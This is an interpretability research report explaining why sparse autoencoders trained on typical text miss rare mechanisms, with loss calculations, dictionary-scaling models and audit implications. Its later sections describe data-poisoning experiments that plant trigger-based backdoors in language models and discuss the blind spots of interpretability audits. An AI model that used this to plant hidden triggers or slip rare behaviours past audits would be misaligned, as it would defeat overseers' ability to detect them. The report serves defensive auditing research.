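# Rarely active mechanisms and why decompositions trained on typical data miss them

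## Background: decompositions, superposition and rare mechanisms

A decomposition of a neural network divides its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) into many simple parts, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a trained network's behaviour through the computations inside it, learn decompositions from data. Most often they run the network on a large sample of text, collect its activations, and train a second model to rebuild them from as few parts at a time as possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists decomposition as the first of three steps in reverse engineering, followed by describing what each part does and checking the description. Anything the decomposition leaves out is not described or checked in the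 later steps.

Some computations in a network matter on very few inputs. A language model might contain one that changes its output on only one input in a hundred million. Typical data is a sample of the text that the model processes in training or in use. It may contain a handful of these rare inputs or none, so a decomposition trained on it gains almost nothing by accounting for them. The computation may still be the one an auditor most needs to know about, because a model can do serious harm on a rare input.

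### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has up to a few thousand entries, or dimensions, in large models. These activations change with every input. The model computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's using its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training.

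A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a direction in Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In this picture, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present in the input, each scaled by how intensely the feature is present. For an audit, two numbers describe a feature: its firing rate *p*, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and its strength *a*, the length of the vector it adds when active.

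The definition of a feature is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input or any concept a human could understand, then provisionally settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of a satisfactory formal definition among the field's open problems. There is therefore no agreed unit for counting a model's features, which matters for some of the estimates below.

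### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *d*. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature fires, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears to fire slightly too.

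Whether a network benefits from superposition depends on how often features fire. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

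In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) analyzed this trade-off in large versions of the same toy network, with all features firing at the same rate. Leaving a feature out adds an error roughly proportional to that rate. Representing it adds an error that grows roughly with the square of the rate, because interference causes error when features fire together, and that error shrinks as the network gets wider. As features become rarer, the error from keeping them therefore falls faster than the error from dropping them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, states the same rule informally, saying that frequent or important features tend to get the cleaner directions and that rare ones can be packed in with less added error.

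Networks do not always represent rare features, even though doing so takes little capacity. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a network represented every feature only above a critical width, which grows with the average number of features active at once. Below that width, when features fired at different rates, the network represented the frequent ones and lost the rare ones. Real language models seem to be above the critical width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open models and found strong superposition, in which a network represents all its features with overlap between them, in every family. The paper's theory leaves out the transformer layers and mainly concerns the vectors that stand for tokens, so it is weaker evidence about abstract concepts.

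The network can store one more rare feature by letting it overlap with thousands of others, but a decomposition must use a whole part to show that feature separately.

### Rare features and rare mechanisms

A mechanism is a computation that the network's weights carry out and that matters to the output on some inputs but not others. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They also note that a weight can go unused on an input because it reads from directions in which the activation vector has no component, or because it feeds a neuron whose output is zero.

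A mechanism's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it matters to the output, which can be lower than the fraction on which it responds at all. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish the two because later layers may suppress the effect of a piece of a weight matrix, even when that piece interacts strongly with the activations at its own layer.

A rare mechanism need not involve a rare feature. Suppose one feature marks a certain kind of configuration file, another marks a certain date format, and each fires independently on one token in ten thousand. A mechanism that acts only when both fire will matter on one token in a hundred million. A researcher could have catalogued both features and still not know what the model does when they fire together. In principle, a rare feature can also use a common mechanism. The name of an obscure village may be a very rare feature, yet pass through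 the same weights that handle the names of all towns.

In theory, a network can compute many such combinations with few neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers a network that must compute, for every pair among *m* on-off inputs, whether both are on. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, about *m*²/2 in all. In a more compact design, each neuron detects whether at least two inputs in a random subset are on, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs of a pair gives the answer for that pair. When few inputs are on at once, this design needs only about *m*^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and no neuron is dedicated to a particular pair. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a small trained network behaved similarly on this task, spreading each computation as widely as it could even when it had enough neurons to give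 every pair its own.

These are toy problems, and nobody knows how much of a large model works like this, but they show why inspecting neurons one by one is a poor way to look for a rare mechanism. Finding the right feature is not enough either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that being able to decode a feature from the activations does not establish that the network uses it downstream.

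### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a two-layer network that rebuilds activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and *N* is the number of latents. For an activation vector *x*, the first layer (the encoder) computes how active each latent is, and the second (the decoder) adds up the corresponding directions:

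$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, with length one; $w_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ are further learned weights and offsets; and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent can be fully off. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\right]$$

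The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the true activations and the reconstructed ones. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents, weighted by the constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents per token and a worse reconstruction. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens of the training sample. This averaging causes most of the trouble with rare features, because a missing latent raises the loss only on tokens where its feature is active, and for a very rare feature those tokens barely change the average.

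Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose this simple encoder over stronger algorithms for two reasons. It can handle very large datasets (they used 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model), and a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

The loss doesn't guarantee that a latent corresponds to a feature, so it helps to keep the two terms distinct. The latents also depend on the training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) argue more broadly that researchers usually train SAEs on the same general-purpose text as the model, and so miss concepts that are rare in that text.

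Many latents never come to represent anything. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and called a latent dead if it did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest. This test can also count a working latent as dead. A latent for a feature that occurs on one token in a hundred million has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of ten million.

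An SAE describes the activations that pass between mechanisms, and the mechanisms themselves require further analysis. Parameter decomposition breaks down the weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder called the Δ component. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second learned function estimates each subcomponent's causal importance on every token, a number between 0 and 1 for whether the model needs it there. Training keeps the number of needed subcomponents small while requiring the output to be preserved when any combination of the others is removed. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, where a token needed an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026),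 which proposes a competing method, reports that the decomposition becomes uninterpretable on larger models.

### The dark-matter conjecture

In July 2024 Chris Olah argued, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), that features too rare for any current dictionary might be the majority. His team had recently trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and there are presumably at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. This suggested that there were at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, and that the missing ones were correspondingly rarer in the data. Olah made a similar argument about people, since Claude could answer questions about him but the team was a long way from extracting a feature for him. He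 also suggested that there might be features for individual memorised passages, which could be very numerous and very rare.

Olah called these features a kind of "dark matter" and compared dictionary learning to a telescope that had so far picked out only the brighter stars. He thought it might be effectively impossible to resolve features below some level of rarity without a significant breakthrough. He left open whether someone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

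Olah's estimate is a conjecture from mid-2024, published on a page meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It also assumes that a model that knows about a coffee shop has a feature for that coffee shop, which may not be true. The model might instead represent the shop through a combination of more common features, such as the neighbourhood, the type of business and the words in the name. In that case there would be far fewer missing features than Olah supposed, but the combination would be just as rare, and so would any mechanism that responded to it. Olah added that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. That is true for average performance, but audits often examine something other than average performance.

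Later work has refined the conjecture without settling it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that if every feature is either on or off, the best dictionary of a given size covers only the most frequent features, much as in the telescope image. Some features, however, take a continuous range of values, like positions around a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more and more latents to cover a common feature of this kind, so a larger dictionary might find few additional rare features. They could not determine whether SAEs on real models do this.

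*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" in a different sense, to mean all the variation in the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct, whatever the cause. A simple linear function of the activations can predict much of this error. An SAE could have low reconstruction error and still lack every very rare feature, because such features contribute so little variation.

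### The auditor's question

Some safety assessments already use decompositions. In the alignment assessment it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic used SAE features, among other interpretability methods, to investigate the model's behaviour. Anyone who runs or judges such an analysis needs to know what it could have missed, and in particular its detection floor, the lowest firing rate at which the decomposition reliably recovers a mechanism.

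This report begins with how much a mechanism of a given firing rate and strength contributes to the loss, and uses that to work out how large a dictionary would have to be to include it and how much training data it would need. It then covers two possible ways around the problem, which are judging a dictionary by its effect on the model's outputs and decomposing weights instead of activations. When typical data is not enough, an auditor who suspects a particular domain can add examples from it, and one who has no particular domain in mind can search for inputs that activate something unknown. Models with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a rare pattern in the input, can be used to test whether dictionaries find such things in practice, and mechanisms planted at known firing rates can be used to measure the detection floor. Even after these searches and tests, the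 auditor still has to put a bound on what remains unfound.

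## Calculating a rare mechanism's share of the loss

An SAE can detect a mechanism only through the vector that the mechanism writes into the activations. If a mechanism writes a vector of length *a* on a fraction *p* of tokens, the activations at that point in the network contain a feature with strength *a* and firing rate *p*. To a first approximation, *a*, *p* and the sparsity penalty λ determine how much the loss of an SAE trained there falls when one of its latents represents the feature. A mechanism that writes nothing at the layer being studied does not contribute to the loss there, even if it is important elsewhere.

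### The cost of omitting a feature

Suppose a feature is either on or off, and adds the vector *a v* when it is on, where *v* is a direction of length one. Take an SAE that has no latent for this feature, and let *e* be the error it makes in reconstructing everything else. On a token where the feature fires, the total error is *e* + *a v*, and its squared length is

$$\lVert e + a v\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 + 2a\,(e\cdot v) + a^2$$

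The middle term averages to zero if the other errors are unrelated to the feature. Omitting the feature then adds *a*² on average to the squared error on the fraction *p* of tokens where it is active and nothing on the rest, so the average reconstruction loss rises by *p·a*².

The SAE's constant offset can reproduce the feature's average contribution, which reduces the loss from missing the feature to *p*(1 − *p*)*a*², but the difference is negligible for a rare feature. If the feature's strength varies from token to token, *a*² is its average squared strength over the tokens where it fires.

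The loss squares a feature's strength, so a feature that fires a hundred times less often than another must be ten times as strong to add as much to the loss when omitted. Strength can make up for only a little rarity, because a feature is rarely much longer than a typical activation vector.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature fires on one token in a hundred million (*p* = 10⁻⁸) with *a*² = 1, in a model whose activations have a total variance of 100 per token. Total variance is the average squared distance between an activation vector and the mean activation vector. On the tokens where it fires, the feature's contribution is about 1% of the total variance. Omitting the feature adds 10⁻⁸ to the loss averaged over all tokens, which is 10⁻¹⁰ of the total variance.

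Real SAEs have errors far larger than this. Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may have been unexplained. In the example, an SAE that leaves 35% unexplained has an average error of 35 per token, which is 3.5 billion times the error added by missing the feature. The last column of the table shows how many equally rare features an SAE would have to learn to raise its explained variance by one percentage point.

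| Firing rate *p* | Cost of omission (*a*² = 1) | Share of total variance | Features worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 thousand |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 million |

Even an auditor who examined the right token might notice nothing unusual in the reconstruction error. The missing feature would raise the error there from about 35 to about 36, and errors can easily vary by more than that between tokens.

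Shares of total variance can also mislead when a single component of the activations dominates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some models such a component can hide a large error in the rest. If one made up 60 of the 100 units of variance in the example, an SAE could explain 65% of the variance by reconstructing all of that component but only 5 of the other 40 units.

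### The saving from a dedicated latent

Adding a latent for the feature removes most of the error but incurs the sparsity penalty. Suppose the latent points in the direction *v*, fires only when the feature is present, and then has activity *f*. On each of those tokens the feature now contributes (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* to the loss, where the first term is the remaining error and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives

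$$-2(a-f)+\lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

so the best activity falls short of the true strength by λ/2. Substituting it back gives a loss of λ*a* − λ²/4 on each firing token, compared with *a*² without the latent. The average saving is

$$p\left[a^2 - \lambda a + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right] = p\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

This is positive for every *p* above zero, provided that *a* is greater than λ/2. Both the error and the penalty arise only on tokens where the feature fires, so *p* multiplies the whole expression and does not affect the best value of *f*. The penalty therefore sets a minimum strength for a feature to be worth representing, but no minimum firing rate.

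*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, derives the same optimum and tests it on SAEs for a 70-million-parameter model. Retraining the latents' output scales and directions without the sparsity penalty measured how much the penalty had suppressed each latent. Weak latents grew proportionally more than strong ones, as the formula predicts, but frequent latents also grew more than infrequent ones, which contradicts it. The comparison left out the most infrequent latents, which were essentially dead, so it does not test the formula for very rare features.

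The minimum strength can be substantial. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, after scaling the activations so that their average squared length equaled the number of dimensions. A feature therefore needed a strength above 2.5 for a latent representing it to reduce the loss. They did not publish the model's size, but if it had 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation vector would have length 64, and the minimum would be about 4% of that.

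Other sparsity penalties lead to the same conclusion about firing rate. Michaud and colleagues consider features of strength 1 and a penalty that can add a fixed λ to the loss for each active latent. The reduction in loss is then *p*(1 − λ), which is again proportional to *p*. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reduces the shortfall in activity by calculating separately whether a latent is on and how active it is. This makes the reconstruction of the SAE's learned features more accurate, but it does not make rare features more frequent in the data.

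### How rare features lose out

With unlimited latents, unlimited data and perfect training, an SAE would therefore represent every sufficiently strong feature, however rare. Rarity matters in practice because latents and data are limited and training is imperfect.

A limited set of latents goes first to the features whose representation reduces the loss most. A latent for a feature with *p* = 10⁻⁸ reduces the loss only a thousandth as much as a latent for an equally strong feature with *p* = 10⁻⁵.

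The training sample may also contain too few examples of a rare mechanism. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, in which a feature with *p* = 10⁻⁸ would fire about five times. If it never fired, representing it would not reduce the training loss at all.

Even when examples are present, training may not make use of them. Korznikov and colleagues updated their SAEs about 122,000 times, on batches of roughly 4,100 tokens, so only about five updates would involve the rare feature. A standard latent also receives no correction from tokens on which it is off, because ReLU is flat below zero. For the SAE to start learning the feature, some latent must already respond to it at least weakly, and must keep that response through tens of thousands of updates on unrelated text.

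#### False firings

The saving formula assumes that the latent never fires when the feature is absent. This condition is hard to meet for a very rare feature, because almost every token lacks the feature and could trigger a false firing. A false firing at full activity adds at least as much loss as a correct one removes. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* makes the related point that the rarer a feature is, the more of its latent's activity will come from accidental overlap with other features.

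Suppose the rest of the activation in the worked example behaves like random noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Along the feature's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A latent that fires above 0.5 would fire falsely on about 7 tokens in 10,000, or nearly 70,000 times for each occurrence of the feature. Cutting false firings to one token in a hundred million requires a threshold of about 0.88, at which the latent misses roughly a fifth of the real occurrences. The saving would still be positive in this model, but smaller than the formula gives. A trained encoder might do better by cancelling some of the interference, and real interference is not evenly spread noise.

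#### Partial reconstruction by other latents

The saving is also smaller if existing latents already reconstruct part of the feature. The name of an obscure village may activate latents for place names and for rural life, and the directions of those latents may overlap with the village's own. If they rebuild a fraction *r* of the feature's squared length, then, leaving the sparsity penalty aside, omitting the feature costs only

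$$p\,a^2(1-r)$$

A single latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the feature can reconstruct 0.8², or 64%, of the feature's squared length. If other latents together reconstruct 90%, the added loss in the worked example falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents don't match any feature. In an experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues forced every latent's direction to stay close to a random starting point. The SAE still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. A large dictionary can evidently approximate many activation vectors using directions barely adjusted to the data, so a good reconstruction of a rare input is weak evidence that the dictionary has a latent for what is rare about that input.

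Features that tend to fire together complicate the calculation further. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows that the latent for one such feature can stop firing on some tokens where the feature is present, because another latent represents the feature there instead. The reduction in loss then depends on the group of features, so it cannot be calculated for each one separately.

#### A test with known features

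Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with firing rates from about 6% to about 3 in a million, and trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

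The *p·a*² rule explains how an SAE can reconstruct well and still miss many features. Given the range of firing rates in this test, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of the variance, and the rarest half account for less than 1%.

There was one latent available for every feature, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the result. When all features fired at the same rate, on one sample in 160, the most successful design recovered 99.9% of them, so its fall to 43% isolates the effect of unequal firing rates fairly well. The other three designs recovered almost nothing even with equal rates, because of a training failure unrelated to rarity.

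### If the network learned it, why can't a decomposition?

One objection to this account is that the network also learned by minimising an average over its training data. A mechanism that mattered on one token in a hundred million contributed just as rarely to that average. If the network learned the mechanism anyway, a decomposition trained the same way should be able to find it.

Networks do fail to learn some rare things, for much the same reason that SAEs do. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain that a network has limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces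 the average loss most. The objection therefore applies only to mechanisms that reduced the network's loss enough to be learned. But even these mechanisms can contribute almost nothing to a decomposition's loss, because training a decomposition differs from training a network in several ways.

#### A larger loss on each rare token

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, which can be very large. Suppose a rare mechanism raises that probability from 1 in 20,000 to nearly 1, lowering the loss on that token by about 10. If the model's average loss is 2 and the mechanism matters on one token in a hundred million, it accounts for about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the total loss, which is 500 times the share of 10⁻¹⁰ in the worked example.

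The reconstruction loss depends on a vector's length, but a short vector can have a large effect on the output. This is a reason to judge a dictionary by its effect on the model's outputs as well as by its reconstruction. Checking the outputs does not help with a mechanism that the network learned even though it has little effect on the network's own loss.

#### Far more training tokens

Networks also train on much more data than decompositions usually do. A mechanism with *p* = 10⁻⁸ would matter about 150,000 times in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, an open model Meta released in 2024. It would matter about 80 times in the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used for their SAE, and about 5 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used.

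A network may not need many of those occurrences. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that language models score above chance on tests of words that appeared only once in their training data. The models may have learned each word from that single example, or they may have inferred its meaning from the pieces of the word.

#### Concentrated examples

The network may have learned the mechanism entirely from atypical data. After pretraining, the main stage of training, developers train a model further on much smaller, selected datasets. If one example in a hundred in such a dataset uses a mechanism, but only one input in a hundred million does in later use, the mechanism was a million times more common when the network learned it. A decomposition trained on typical data averages its loss over inputs like those in later use, where the mechanism is rare.

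When the examples appear in training also matters. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions at different points in the pretraining of language models with a billion parameters. The final models did not retain text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they memorised text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. An SAE trained on typical text in random order gives no such advantage to the material the network saw last.

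#### Poisoning experiments

The most direct evidence on how few examples a network needs to learn a behavior comes from experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish through each dataset, then checked whether the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

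With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 the researchers did not observe it working. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The trigger phrase appeared about once per billion tokens in the largest dataset, a tenth as often as the feature in the worked example. But the gibberish continued for several hundred tokens after each trigger, so the mechanism producing it was active on perhaps six tokens in ten million.

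In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples this took. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for a different planted behaviour, although that behaviour took several hundred poisoned examples.

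These results weaken the objection considerably. If a network needs a roughly fixed number of examples to learn a behaviour, those examples can make up a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows. A decomposition usually trains on a sample of fixed size, which will then contain fewer of them. A random sample of 8 billion tokens from the largest poisoned dataset would contain about eight of the 250 documents, and a sample of 500 million would probably contain none. After deployment, a sample of ordinary use might contain no triggers, since only the attacker knows them.

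The fixed number does not hold in general. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. They held model size constant, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly increased it along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues also tested a single rule linking a trigger to gibberish, which is probably easier to learn than the many separate passages Wei and colleagues used. They found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one would survive the usual training after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more complex behaviour that did have to survive that training. They needed far more poisoned text for reliable success and found that the results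 depended strongly on model size.

A mechanism's rarity in the training data need not prevent a decomposition from finding it. If a decomposition had enough latents, and was trained on the data that taught the network the mechanism with a loss that gave the mechanism similar weight, it would have much the same information to learn from as the network had. But an SAE trained to reconstruct activations on a modest sample of typical text has neither the same data nor a comparable loss.

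## Choosing the dictionary size

Training assigns a limited set of latents first to the features that reduce the loss most, so an auditor looking for a rare feature needs a dictionary large enough to cover nearly all the more common features too. The required size depends on how many features are more common and how many latents each one takes up. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

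### Which concepts had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer. To test whether a concept had its own latent, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. For example, an explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman just passed, while one that mentioned him only as an example of such physicists failed.

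Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To see what determined whether a concept had a latent, the researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies, and estimated each frequency by counting the name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents began to appear was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

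$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

The largest SAE had about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They concluded that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

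They could not tell which frequency of a concept mattered, the one in the SAEs' training data or the one in the model's own, because the two datasets were very similar. This matters to an auditor because adding examples of a concept to the SAE's data should produce a latent for it if that data is why the latent is missing, but no change to the data will help if the model saw too little of the concept to form a distinct feature.

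The study also counted names rather than measuring firing rates. A latent for a city may fire on descriptions of the city, on its name in other languages, and on several tokens for each mention. If it fires on ten tokens per mention, its firing rate is ten times the frequency of the name. The threshold would then be higher as a firing rate than as a name count, so an auditor who applied the rule to a firing rate would be too optimistic.

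Anyone who automates this kind of test should also run it on an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts in images and found that the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

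### Concepts expressed by several latents

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Together these latents specify New York City, though neither does alone. Some of the London boroughs that lacked their own latents may have been represented this way.

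This is enough to reconstruct the activations but not to discover the concept. An auditor who already suspects a particular trigger can run it through the model and see which latents fire together. Without a suspected trigger, the auditor would have to search combinations of latents, and 12 million alive latents form about 70 trillion pairs.

The label on a common latent can also leave out a rare concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In a dictionary of 131,072, separate latents cover these subjects. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for the latent in the smaller dictionary might label it "transformation" and miss that it also fires on questions about the films' robots.

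### A model of how latents are allocated

Michaud and colleagues explain the link between frequency and dictionary size by treating SAE training as the allocation of a fixed budget. Feature *i* fires at rate $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave an average loss of $L_i(n_i)$ on the tokens where it fires. If every latent serves only one feature, and different features lie in directions at right angles, the losses simply add up. The best dictionary of size *N* then solves

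$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Both assumptions keep the model simple, but neither holds exactly in real networks, because superposition makes features overlap and some latents serve several features.

#### On-off features

If every feature is either off or on with strength 1, a latent for feature *i* saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$, as before, and more latents for the same feature save nothing further. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for each of the *N* most frequent features.

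Now rank the features by frequency, and suppose that their firing rates follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The loss that a larger dictionary could still remove comes from the features without a latent:

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

The loss of real SAEs also falls roughly as a power law as they grow. When α is close to zero, the firing rates approximately follow Zipf's law, so the *n*th most common feature fires about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. The rarest feature in the dictionary then fires at a rate proportional to 1/*N*. Templeton and colleagues suggested Zipf's law as a possible explanation for their threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial tests for SAEs, uses similar firing rates by default because concepts in natural data tend to follow power laws.

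#### Feature manifolds

A feature manifold is a feature with a continuous range of values. For example, language models represent the days of the week around a circle and colours on a curved surface. In an experiment by Michaud and colleagues, the loss kept improving until dozens of latents covered a single circle, each responding to a narrow arc.

Suppose the loss on every feature falls gradually as it receives more latents, with $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, one more latent would save the same amount wherever it went. That means $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be equal for all features, which gives

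$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \;\propto\; i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ grows without limit as the dictionary covers more features. The most common features then account for a shrinking share of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*.

If β is less than α, the sum converges. A fixed share of the latents then stays on the few most common features, however large the dictionary becomes. The rarest feature found is the one that receives about one latent, so the number of features found, *D*, grows more slowly than *N*:

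$$D(N) \;\propto\; N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, the others were on-off features, and α was 0.5. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Setting β to 0.05 reproduces this result. The savings balance when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the other features share about 3 million. The rarest feature found is then about 200 times as frequent as it would be if the dictionary used one latent per feature.

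The total loss still follows a power law in this regime, now proportional to $N^{-\beta}$, so a steadily falling loss is not evidence that a larger dictionary has learned new features.

#### Which regime applies in practice

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true values of α and β. They measured how quickly firing rates fall with rank among the latents of two SAEs for the model Gemma 2, and found exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate looks mistaken. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34.

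To estimate β, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough that a manifold could absorb huge numbers of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. The researchers consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not absorb so many latents in practice.

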